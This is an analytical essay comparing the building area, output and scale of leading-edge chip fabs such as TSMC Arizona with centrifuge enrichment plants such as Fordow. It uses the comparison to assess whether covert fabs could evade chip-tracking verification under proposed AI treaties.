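# The Physical Footprint of a Leading-Edge Chip Fab Compared with a Centrifuge Enrichment Plant

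## What a chip fab and a centrifuge plant do

A chip fab (short for fabrication plant) is a factory that turns silicon discs into computer chips. A centrifuge enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium until the material can be used in a reactor or, with further enrichment, a bomb. The two have almost nothing in common as engineering, but writers on arms control for artificial intelligence compare them because each is a bottleneck in its supply chain. Training a leading AI system requires advanced chips, and enriching uranium is one of the two practical ways to get the explosive material for a nuclear weapon (the other is making plutonium in a reactor). A state that meant to cheat on a treaty about chips or bombs might well want a secret plant.

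A plant's footprint, meaning the land, buildings, utilities, waste and construction work it needs, partly determines whether the plant could be kept secret. The footprint depends on what happens inside the plant.

### Making chips

The raw material of a fab is the wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon. Leading-edge fabs use the newest processes in volume use to make logic chips, which calculate, unlike memory chips. Their wafers are 300 millimetres across, a size that Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* calls "pizza-size". A finished wafer carries hundreds of chips, or a few dozen if the chips are as big as the ones that train AI systems. Analysts state a fab's size in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. Each wafer then spends about three months in the fab.

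The fab spends most of that time repeating much the same cycle for each of the dozens of thin patterned layers that make up a chip. In deposition, a machine lays a film of metal or insulator over the whole wafer. In patterning, a second machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical and projects an image of the circuit onto it, and a developer then washes away the parts that the light has altered (or, with some chemicals, the parts that it has not). Etching removes the film wherever the coating no longer protects it. The fab then rinses off the residue and adds the next film, aligned with the one below to within a few nanometres. Some layers need several rounds, and the fab also polishes and heats the wafer in between, so the total runs to hundreds of steps.

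Each part of the cycle needs supporting equipment. Deposition and much of the etching happen in vacuum chambers. So does the most advanced patterning, because air absorbs the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light it uses. A fab therefore runs thousands of vacuum pumps. Rinsing needs ultrapure water, stripped of almost all its minerals, particles and organic matter, because tap water would leave minerals behind as it dried. Fabs make this water on site from the ordinary supply. After the rinse it carries acids and other chemicals, so the site has to treat it before discharging it. The spent gases from etching and deposition also need cleaning. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, told an industry conference that each production machine has an average of 50 process and utility connections, according to Semiconductor Digest.

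Dust explains most of the rest. The usual American scale for clean air counts the particles half a micrometre across or larger in a cubic foot. One such particle makes a room "class one", as AZ Big Media's *Cleanroom construction mirrors semiconductor growth* explains, and ten make it class ten. Half a micrometre sounds small, but it would cover more than a dozen of the finest wires on a current chip laid side by side. The number of steps makes matters worse. Suppose that each step had a 99.9% chance of leaving a given chip unspoiled, and that there were 700 steps. Then 0.999 to the power 700, or about half, of the chips would survive. (The figures are only an illustration, but they show why fab engineers worry about faults that would be trivial in a shorter process.)

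Chipmaking happens in a cleanroom, a production space where fans constantly circulate filtered air to keep particles out. Staff wear full-body suits to hold in lint, hair and flakes of skin. MobileSyrup, whose reporter toured Intel's Fab 52 in 2025, describes a class ten room where the air circulates six times a minute.

Moving that much air requires a lot of building space. Intel shows the air's route in a virtual tour of one of its fabs. Outside air enters through rooftop handling units, which set its temperature and humidity. Fans push it through filters and down through the cleanroom ceiling. It carries stray particles down past the machines and through perforated floor tiles to the level below, then travels sideways and back up to the fans. The air has to keep circulating even when no wafers are moving, so the system is a steady load on the electricity supply.

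An Intel fab accordingly has four levels, and three of them exist to support the fourth:

- The fan deck, at the top, holds the equipment that filters the air and keeps it at the right temperature and humidity.
- The cleanroom holds the production machines.
- The clean subfab, directly beneath, holds pumps, transformers and power cabinets, along with the pipes that carry gases, liquids, waste and exhaust to and from each machine.
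- The utility level, at the bottom, holds electrical panels, chillers, compressors and the large mains that feed the pipes above.

According to Intel, the main building of a typical fab contains more pieces of utility equipment (1,500) than production machines (1,200). Intel protects the patterning machines from vibration with an extra-thick floor of concrete and steel. More equipment stands outside. SEMI's *Construction*, a page from the industry's trade association, lists a central utility plant, electrical substations and wastewater treatment among the ordinary parts of a fab site. Micron's planned fab in Idaho is similar, with four storeys and its own central utility plant, according to *Draft Environmental Assessment Micron Boise* from NIST, the US standards agency, which has also administered federal chip subsidies. That fab is for memory chips, which need a different process but the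 same kind of air, water and power.

### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need fuel that is 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons need a much higher concentration. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight.

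To do that, the plant needs uranium as a gas. It uses uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when gently warmed or at low pressure. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in weight between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium.

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins very fast. The spin presses the heavier molecules towards the wall a little more strongly than the lighter ones, and the machine gives out two streams, one slightly enriched in uranium-235 and one slightly depleted. Both the separation and the flow in a single machine are small. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, put the gas inside one machine at a few grams and the flow through it at milligrams per second. A useful plant therefore links many machines in a cascade. Machines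 in series raise the enrichment, because each one further enriches gas from the one before, and machines in parallel raise the quantity.

Plant capacity needs a unit that covers both how much uranium comes out and how far the plant has enriched it. That unit is the separative work unit, or SWU. The separative work for a batch is

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

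P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream. V, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and increases as the mixture gets purer in either direction. With masses in kilograms, the result is in SWU.

Making one kilogram of uranium at 4% for ordinary reactor fuel takes about nine kilograms of natural uranium and about 5.3 SWU, if the waste is left at 0.3%. The other eight kilograms become depleted uranium, which operators keep on site in steel cylinders. The cylinders accumulate over the years and are one of the more distinctive features of an enrichment site.

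Despite its name, separative work is not a measure of energy, as Wood and colleagues point out. Two plants with the same capacity in SWU can use very different amounts of electricity. The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which takes far more electricity than centrifuges. It pumps uranium hexafluoride against porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in a diffusion stage's enriched stream is at most 1.004 times the ratio in its depleted stream, compared with typically 1.2 to 1.5 times for a centrifuge. A diffusion plant therefore needs far more stages, with hundreds or thousands of large compressors to push the gas through them. When Wood and colleagues wrote, two diffusion plants were still operating, in the United States and France, but both have since closed.

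The enormous wartime and Cold War diffusion works, which many people still picture when they hear "enrichment plant," were hard to hide. A centrifuge plant of the same capacity uses a small fraction of the power, and it leaks very little gas because most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure.

### Why anyone compares them

The comparison comes from proposals, most of them made since 2023, for treaties that would restrain the most powerful AI systems by controlling the chips that train them. Nuclear material was the obvious precedent for controlling a dangerous technology internationally through its physical ingredients. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry of chips to the accounting of nuclear material, and controls on the upstream chip supply chain to restrictions on enrichment. In that comparison, the fab corresponds to the enrichment plant. *Domestic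 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would track their most advanced chips. It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1960s agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

Fabs become important when chips have to be tracked. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to relying on someone spotting a secret data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on tracking chips to verify its limits. Any such scheme starts with a count of the chips leaving known fabs. Chips from an unknown fab would appear in no register, and better inspection of the declared sites would not find them.

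The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, originally concentrated on the facilities that states declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that this system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although outsiders discovered the weapons programmes concerned, or governments abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. The agency investigated what turned out to be secret facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, its leads came mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War. Centrifuge plants are harder to find because they use little power and leak very little material, and Wood and colleagues conclude that searching for one by its leaks is impractical unless one already knows where to look.

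Most who have considered the question think a secret fab would be easier to find than a secret centrifuge plant. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that covert fabs cannot make leading AI chips today because of the size and complexity required. They expect this to remain true for some years, but to become less so as violations require less computing power. Baker writes that secret production at undeclared fabs could "theoretically" happen, and suggests looking for signs of construction, monitoring the sales of fab suppliers and inspecting suspicious sites. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also proposes watching for new fabs, and says satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm that an existing fab had shut down.

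Two different arguments are mixed together here, and I think it is worth separating them.

Part of the confidence rests on equipment. One company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) counted fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. *The Closing Window* (2026) says governments should preserve this concentration through export controls because it leaves fewer sites to monitor. The rest of the confidence rests on physical size, which would still be an obstacle for a state that already had the machines or had learned to build its own. A comparison of footprints bears only on the argument from size.

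An outsider looking for a chip fab would probably have to rely more on the building and what flows into and out of it than one looking for an enrichment plant. Uranium is radioactive, and enrichment releases characteristic particles that inspectors can detect near a site. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

Six quantities describe the physical footprint of either kind of plant: building area, cleanroom volume, electricity, water, waste and construction time. Outsiders can observe these mainly through satellite imagery and utility records. Satellites can photograph buildings and construction sites and record surface heat without the host government's consent. Utility records, such as meter readings and supply contracts, can show electricity and water use far more exactly, but someone has to hand them over or leak them.

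This comparison uses two enrichment plants (a plant with 1,000 centrifuges and Iran's underground plant at Fordow) and two fabs (a small leading-edge fab and a large commercial one). If it set only a giant fab against a tiny enrichment plant, the result would reflect size as much as type.

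## Choosing plants of comparable importance

Most people picture a fab as a commercial plant with tens of thousands of wafer starts a month. It looks enormous beside the kind of enrichment plant that most worries inspectors, a small one built to supply a few bombs, partly because the comparison is between a business and a weapons programme.

Enrichment plants also vary widely in size. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) estimates that fuelling a one-gigawatt reactor takes about 110,000 SWU a year. Its example of a small military plant has a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year. A plant that fuelled a single reactor would have about 22 times the capacity of one that made roughly a bomb's worth of uranium a year, and commercial plants fuel many reactors.

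Commercial fabs are large mainly because their owners have to spread the cost of building and equipping them over as many wafers as possible. For a fab making the newest chips, that cost can be $25 billion to $35 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). A government that wanted chips for a secret project could put up with expensive wafers. Iran likewise put up with expensive enrichment. Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, had little doubt that it could have bought enrichment more cheaply abroad.

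A fairer comparison needs plants of similar importance to a state that is breaking a treaty.

### Two enrichment plants

Habib's example, the smaller one, has 1,000 centrifuges of the P-2 type, a Pakistani design, each doing about 5 SWU a year. Habib estimates that it could make 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium annually. The formula for separative work gives about 26 kilograms, because the plant does 5,000 SWU a year and a kilogram at 90% takes about 193 SWU if the waste is left at 0.3% uranium-235.

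The plant's annual output of 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium contains 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235. This is close to the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. The plant therefore produces enough material for about one bomb a year.

The reference plant is Fordow as Iran declared it in 2009, before Iran installed better machines there and the United States bombed the site in June 2025. Habib's plant is only a design, whereas IAEA inspectors visited Fordow in October 2009, a month after Iran told the agency about it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran was building Fordow to hold sixteen cascades, with about 3,000 centrifuges in all.

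Fordow had three times as many centrifuges as Habib's plant but much less capacity. Iran planned to install only the IR-1, its oldest model. Barzashka and Oelrich calculated from IAEA data that the IR-1 was achieving 0.44 SWU per machine per year at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1.4 to 3. At 0.44, Fordow would do about 1,300 SWU a year, roughly a quarter of the capacity of Habib's plant. Barzashka and Oelrich calculated that it would need more than 3.4 years to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity of bomb-grade material, or about a year if it started from uranium already enriched for reactors. They concluded that Fordow made sense only with better machines or as one of several similar sites.

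Their 0.44 is an average for a whole plant. They could not tell whether the machines were poor or Iran had linked them inefficiently, though they suspected both. Iran also told the inspectors that it could refit Fordow with more advanced centrifuges. If all 3,000 places held machines that each did 5 SWU a year, the plant would have more than ten times the capacity in much the same space. Urenco, a European enrichment company, has a model that does about 40 SWU a year, and 2,750 of those would be enough for Habib's one-gigawatt reactor. So neither the number of centrifuges nor the size of the hall that holds them is a good guide to a plant's capacity.

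### From wafers to chips

The large reference plant for chips is the first Arizona fab built by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips. TSMC announced it in 2020 as a fab for 20,000 wafers a month. According to the encyclopaedia article *TSMC Arizona*, it began in early 2025 at about 10,000, with a plan to reach 30,000. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) described it in July 2026 as still increasing production. The estimates here use the original 20,000.

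The small reference plant is a hypothetical leading-edge fab with 1,000 wafer starts a month, one-twentieth as many. Even that is a lot of chips:

chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × share that work

A die is a rectangle of circuitry cut from a finished wafer. A fab that makes 1,000 wafers a month, with 60 large dies on each and 60% of them working, produces 1,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.6 = 432,000 working dies a year.

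Those last two values are only illustrative, so we can replace them with figures for a real product, Nvidia's B200. The B200 is an accelerator, a chip specialised for AI calculations. It belongs to the Blackwell generation, which had largely displaced its predecessor in Nvidia's production by late 2025, and it uses the same family of processes as the Arizona fab. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) lists it with 1,600 square millimetres of silicon. A patterning machine cannot expose that much area at once, so Nvidia joins two dies of about 800 square millimetres each.

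A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is

N ≈ π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S),

where d is the usable diameter and S the area of a die. The second term allows for the incomplete rectangles around the rim. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many wafers AI chips use, leaves out 3 millimetres at the edge, which makes d 294 millimetres. The formula then gives 84.9 − 23.1, or 61 whole dies. The illustrative 60 was about right, but each accelerator needs two of them, which halves the number of finished products.

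There is also a loss when the dies go into their package. Epoch AI puts the share that survives at 95% to 99% for the simpler kind of advanced packaging, and assumes somewhat less for the kind that Blackwell uses. Taking 95% as a slightly generous round number, a small fab with 60% of its dies working would supply

1,000 × 12 × 61 × 0.6 ÷ 2 × 0.95 ≈ 209,000 accelerators a year.

The share of dies that work, known as the yield, is the least certain number in the calculation. Most faults come from small defects scattered over the wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. A simple and widely used estimate, the Murphy model, is

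Y = [(1 − e^(−DA)) / DA]²,

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 47% of 800-square-millimetre dies would have no defect at all. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, use 0.15 as their example, and the share falls to 34%.

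A die with a defect can often still be sold. Kuruppu and colleagues describe how chip companies switch off the faulty parts, along with some working ones, so that every chip sold has the same number of active parts. Nvidia's H100, the main product of the generation before Blackwell, has 132 of the 144 processing units in its design switched on. This practice probably explains why Epoch AI gives typical yields of 50% to 85% for advanced processes even though so few large dies are flawless.

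A new fab might do much worse, especially in a state without access to TSMC's experience. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) handles the problem by drawing the defect density at random from a range many times over, instead of trusting one value. The same caution applies here:

| Share of dies that work | Accelerators a year, small fab | Accelerators a year, first Arizona fab |
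|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35,000 | 0.7 million |
| 25% | 87,000 | 1.7 million |
| 50% | 174,000 | 3.5 million |
| 60% | 209,000 | 4.2 million |
| 85% | 296,000 | 5.9 million |

The Arizona column assumes that the fab makes only B200s, which is far from true. Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026. Hundreds of phone chips fit on a wafer, though, and Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) points out that a count of chips does not show how much of a fab's capacity a customer is using.

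Even with very low yields, the small fab would still produce tens of thousands of accelerators a year. A state with a defect problem could also design smaller dies and join more of them together, though this would make packaging more difficult. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* proposes a processor built from dies of 112 square millimetres. About 90% of dies that size would be free of defects at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, according to the Murphy model.

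The small fab would have a tiny share of the world market. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates total about 3.8 million wafers in 2025 for the 3- and 5-nanometre processes and their variants, and the small fab's 12,000 wafers are about 0.3% of that. But only a small part of the total goes into AI chips. The four largest US designers of AI accelerators used about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025, or roughly 345,000. The small fab could supply about 3% of that amount, and the Arizona fab about 70%.

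### How small a fab can be

Habib calls the centrifuge plant a "very modular design" whose capacity an owner can build up in stages. A state that wants half as much enriched uranium can install roughly half as many machines. Fabs do not scale down this way, because a wafer has to pass through every kind of tool in the process, so a fab needs at least one of each, even if that tool is idle for most of the day.

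EUV machines are the extreme case. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) estimates that one machine handles about 160 wafers an hour, that a logic wafer needs about 20 passes, and that the machine is available 84% of the time. At those rates, one machine can process nearly 60,000 wafers a year, or about 5,000 a month. A fab starting 1,000 wafers a month would use only about a fifth of that capacity but would still have to buy a whole machine.

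A post on Longport, an investment platform, estimates that 2 million exposures would take 3.5 machines, presumably over a year. That is about 570,000 exposures per machine, roughly half the rate above. The small fab would need 240,000, so it still would not use the full capacity of one machine.

Relying on a single EUV machine is also risky. At 84% availability, the machine is out of action for about 58 days a year, and the wafers that need it have to wait. An owner who cared about steady output would want a spare, which would double the idle capacity.

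The best evidence on how small a leading-edge fab can be comes from pilot lines, which companies build to develop a process before volume production. Rapidus, a Japanese company set up to make 2-nanometre chips, has one at its plant in Hokkaido. According to Tom's Hardware, the plant received its EUV machine in December 2024, and the pilot line began operating in April 2025. DQIndia's *Rapidus achieves significant milestone with prototyping of 2nm GAA transistors* reports that by June the company had connected more than 200 pieces of production equipment and made working prototypes of the transistors, the switches that make up a chip.

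Two hundred is a reasonable lower bound for the number of tools, though the true minimum could be higher, since Rapidus's line had yet to produce anything for sale. If the Arizona fab had the 1,200 production machines of Intel's typical fab, and the number of machines scaled in proportion to output, a fab with one-twentieth of the output would need only 60. Rapidus needed more than three times that just to develop its process. The comparison is rough because Intel does not give an output for its typical fab, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

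Rapidus's plans for volume production also suggest the scale at which a fab starts to make commercial sense. DIGITIMES reports that the business plan Rapidus filed with Japan's economy ministry starts at 6,000 wafers a month in the second half of fiscal 2027 and rises to about 25,000 over the following year. On the 2023 estimate, 6,000 wafers a month is slightly more than one EUV machine could handle. Rapidus is counting on the increase to lower its cost per wafer, according to Tom's Hardware.

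The small reference fab is below the size that any company would plan as a business, and probably near the minimum that is physically sensible. It would suit a state that does not care about waste. Its most expensive tools would be mostly idle, so it would already have much of what it needed to make several thousand wafers a month, and an inspector who found one could not assume that it would stay small.

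Neither kind of plant works alone. Dies from a fab become accelerators only when another plant packages them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI lists this memory and advanced packaging as essential inputs, and in 2025 the four largest accelerator designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of both. A state without access to that supply would need more secret plants, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart, in their catalogue of verification methods, write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". Fordow also relied on Natanz, which Iran told inspectors would assemble Fordow's centrifuges and decontaminate its equipment, and a secret plant would have needed a secret source of uranium hexafluoride. The footprints compared here cover only the fab and the enrichment plant, so they understate the size of either programme.

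| Reference plant | Size | Output in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-centrifuge plant | 1,000 P-2 machines, 5,000 SWU | About 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium |
| Fordow, as declared in 2009 | About 3,000 IR-1 machines, 1,300 SWU | Less than a third of a significant quantity |
| Small leading-edge fab | 1,000 wafer starts a month | About 209,000 accelerators at 60% yield |
| First TSMC Arizona fab | 20,000 wafer starts a month | About 4.2 million accelerators at 60% yield |

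### How many chips match a bomb

A bomb needs a certain mass of uranium, and the IAEA has turned that into a number that inspectors use. Chips have no equivalent physical threshold. Ten thousand accelerators are more useful than five thousand, but their usefulness doesn't jump at any point in between, so any threshold depends on a judgement about what AI systems could do.

Governments have not agreed on a threshold for limiting AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or limiting it and found that only four specify a threshold. Some of the thresholds apply to the number of arithmetic operations a group of chips can perform per second. Others apply to the total number of operations used to train a system, and the four proposals would prohibit training at totals ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. At the low end of the hardware thresholds, *An International Agreement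 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s.

The conversion below from these limits to wafers assumes 10^15 operations a second for an H100 and 2.3 × 10^15 for a B200, their approximate speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. For the training total, it also assumes a run of 90 days at 35% of full speed. At 60% yield, a wafer gives about 17 accelerators.

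| Proposed threshold | B200s needed | Wafers | Time for the small fab to start them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (monitoring) | 7 | Less than half of one | Under an hour |
| 10^19 operations a second (prohibition) | 4,300 | 250 | About a week |
| 10^20 operations a second (prohibition) | 43,000 | 2,500 | Two and a half months |
| 10^27 operations in training (prohibition) | 160,000 | 9,200 | Nine months |

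The first chips would come out later than a reader might infer from the last column, because each wafer spends three months in the fab.

At the top of this range, the small fab is a fair match for Habib's plant, since each needs something like a year to reach its threshold. At 10^19 operations a second, a fab with matching output would have about 20 wafer starts a month. Nobody could shrink a fab in proportion to that output, because it would still need the same EUV machine and nearly the same set of other tools as a fab fifty times as productive. The fab therefore compares worse as the threshold falls. An enrichment plant can shrink along with its target, down to very few machines if the owner is willing to wait.

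This complicates Koopmanschap and Barten's expectation that covert fabs will become more feasible as violations require less computing power. Any covert fab needs a minimum set of tools, and the small reference fab is probably already near that minimum. Once a fab reached it, further reductions in the computing power needed would shorten the time it had to run, and perhaps the time inspectors had to find it, but the plant would look much the same. It could become much simpler only if older kinds of chip were good enough, and then it would no longer be a leading-edge fab.

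A much higher threshold would make the Arizona fab relevant. The Longport post estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre filled with Rubin chips, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, needs about 55,000 wafers made with the 3-nanometre process. The small fab would take more than four and a half years to start that many wafers, while a fab the size of Arizona's would take under three months. A state that wanted to match the largest AI companies would need something close to a commercial fab, and the comparable enrichment plant would be one that fuels reactors.

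Whatever the threshold, a state that already has a large declared fab may not need a secret one. Baker separately lists under-reporting production at known fabs and hiding extra machines inside them as ways to make secret chips. The small fab's output is 5% of the Arizona fab's, so hiding 5% of the wafers at a declared fab as large as Arizona's from inspectors would yield as many chips without adding to the footprint.

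## Measuring building area and cleanroom volume

The size of a factory can mean the area of its land, the total floor area of its buildings across all levels, or the area used for production. News reports about fabs often quote one of these without making clear which. According to TSMC (2018), its Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, would have a lot of 42 hectares (420,000 square metres), a total floor area of 950,000 square metres and a cleanroom area of over 160,000 square metres. The floor area is more than twice the land area because the buildings have several levels, and the cleanroom takes up about a sixth of the floor area.

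A fab's cleanroom corresponds to an enrichment plant's centrifuge hall, so production space is the natural basis for comparing them. But production space alone makes a fab look smaller than it is, because a fab needs much more building around its production space than an enrichment plant does.

### Centrifuge halls

Habib estimates that the 1,000-centrifuge plant covers about 500 square metres, a little more than a basketball court. The estimate uses a rule of thumb from the physicist Alexander Glaser, who estimated from aerial views of existing plants that a plant with P-2 machines does about 10 SWU a year per square metre. At that rate, a plant that does 5,000 SWU a year needs 500 square metres, or half a square metre per machine. Because aerial views show roofs, the rule probably covers the production building, including its aisles and pipes, but not offices or the yard where operators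 store cylinders.

The rule works only for P-2 machines. Applied to Fordow's 1,300 SWU, it would give 3,000 centrifuges only 130 square metres, which is far too little. Floor space per machine is a better measure to apply across plants. At half a square metre each, Fordow's machines would need 1,500 square metres.

Iranian planning documents that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018 suggest that the real hall is larger. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, has analysed many of these documents. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) reproduces a drawing that shows the planned centrifuge area as an underground hall of 250 by 13 metres, or 3,250 square metres. Other floor plans in the archive show a rectangle 228 metres long and either 10 or 12 metres wide, with an area of about 2,300 or 2,700 square metres.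 Albright and colleagues treat those as early options.

None of these figures comes from a survey of the finished hall, and the drawings date from before about 2004. When inspectors first visited in October 2009, Iranian workers were cutting away more rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the machines, so the hall may have ended up somewhat bigger than drawn.

Sources also disagree about why Iran dug the Fordow site. Iran told the IAEA that it had converted an existing military tunnel, and *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*, a page from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear threats, likewise describes the site as originally a tunnel facility of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. If the hall was dug for another purpose, its dimensions would reveal little about how much room 3,000 centrifuges need. Albright and colleagues conclude from the archive that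 Iran designed the site for enrichment from the start. The several floor plans support this conclusion, since planners comparing widths were presumably fitting the hall to the machines.

Albright and Pabian (2018), in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout*, laid an archive drawing over a satellite image and found that the drawing's tunnels lined up with the entrances on the ground. The hall appears to run parallel to the mountain ridge. Cotovio and Lendon, in *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs*, report that the main halls are an estimated 80 to 90 metres underground. They write that satellite images of the plant show only five tunnels, a large support structure and a wide security perimeter.

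Fordow therefore has two separate areas that are easy to confuse, the centrifuge hall and the largest surface building. The encyclopaedia article *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant* lists the surface building at about 5,500 square metres, but the figure is weak because the article doesn't indicate who measured it or how. If it is roughly right, someone who mistook this building, the most visible at Fordow, for the plant would overestimate the production space by about 70%. The hall and the building together total some 8,750 square metres, excluding the access tunnels and smaller surface buildings.

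Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, gives Fordow's original design as up to 2,976 centrifuges in two units. The planned hall thus allowed about 1.1 square metres per machine, twice Habib's figure. The hall's shape may explain part of the difference, because a narrow tunnel leaves less choice about where to put aisles and equipment. With Fordow's spacing, Habib's plant would need about 1,100 square metres, so 500 could be too low by a factor of two, though the building would still be small.

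Iran planned a much larger plant at Natanz. NTI's *Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP)* describes three large underground buildings there, two of them halls designed to hold 50,000 centrifuges. At 0.5 to 1.1 square metres per machine, 50,000 centrifuges would need roughly 25,000 to 55,000 square metres. By August 2013, Iran had installed 15,416 centrifuges of its oldest model, less than a third of the planned total. Israel and the United States struck the plant in June 2025.

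The Natanz halls could be far wider than Fordow's because they are shallow. *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022) puts them only eight metres below ground. At that depth, a builder can dig an open pit, construct an ordinary large building and cover it. At Fordow's depth, a hall has to be a tunnel, and the strength of the rock limits its width.

Better centrifuges reduce all these areas. Even with twice as much floor per machine as at Fordow, the 2,750 Urenco centrifuges needed to enrich fuel for Habib's one-gigawatt reactor would fit into about 6,000 square metres, which is less than the floor area of many supermarkets.

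### Site, building and cleanroom at a fab

TSMC bought 1,129 acres (457 hectares) of desert for its Arizona site in 2020, according to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024). That is almost eleven times the lot of Fab 18. Coverage of the project often cites this figure, but it indicates very little about the size of a fab because much of the land is for later plants. TSMC's page, *TSMC Arizona*, lists six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre in its current plans, and the company announced in July 2026 that it intended to build several more fabs. The drainage channel that TSMC built on a neighbouring strip of land to carry stormwater past the site covers 53 acres (about 21 hectares).

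Sites in Taiwan, where land is scarcer, are a better guide to what a fab needs. TSMC plans to complete another fab in Tainan in 2028, and The Online Citizen's *TSMC plans new Tainan fab by 2028* (2026) puts the site at 15.46 hectares. Lokmat Times' *TSMC targets 2028 completion for new Tainan fab amid AI-driven expansion* lists 0.7 hectares for offices, a cafeteria and parking, 3.2 for green space, and 3.56 for roads and disaster prevention. That leaves 8 hectares, presumably for the fab itself and its utility buildings. Fab 18's 42 hectares were for three phases, each in effect a separate fab, so each had about 14 hectares. A single large fab seems to need about 15 hectares, roughly a thirtieth of what TSMC bought in Arizona.

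According to the NIST assessment, TSMC is copying Fab 18 as exactly as the site and local rules allow for its first Arizona fab, the American reference plant. Chipmakers often do this because a process that works in one building may not work properly in a slightly different one. The best available estimate of the Arizona fab's floor area is one-third of Fab 18's planned floor area, or about 317,000 square metres.

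Much of that space is for support facilities. Beyond the usual utility buildings, the assessment lists chemical buildings, a specialty gas system, a hazardous waste building, a warehouse, and a building where staff change into cleanroom suits. Two gas companies are also building their own plants on the site. The Arizona fabs share some of these facilities, as Fab 18's phases presumably do, so a standalone fab would need somewhat more than a third of the total.

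Each of TSMC's first three Arizona fabs will have about twice the cleanroom area of an industry-standard logic fab, according to TSMC (2024). TSMC (2022) made the same comparison for Fab 18, giving each of its eight phases 58,000 square metres of cleanroom, "approximately double the size of a standard logic fab". That implies about 29,000 square metres for a standard fab. SemiWiki carries a similar statement about Fab 22, a newer plant in Kaohsiung, with 280,000 square metres over five phases, or 56,000 each.

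The "standard fab" is a publicity measure whose size has changed over the years. When TSMC expanded Fab 14 for 20-nanometre chips, more than a decade ago, it described 87,000 square metres as four times the size of a typical fab, which would make the typical one about 22,000. (The football pitches in these announcements also vary, from 6,400 square metres each for Fab 18 to nearly 8,000 for Fab 14.) By the older measure, an Arizona cleanroom would have only about 44,000 square metres, but 58,000 is more likely because Arizona is a copy of Fab 18.

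This allows a rough check on the building estimate. Four levels, as in an Intel fab, at 58,000 square metres each would total 232,000 square metres. That leaves about 85,000 of the 317,000 for offices, utility buildings and other space. These proportions are plausible, although TSMC may arrange its levels differently.

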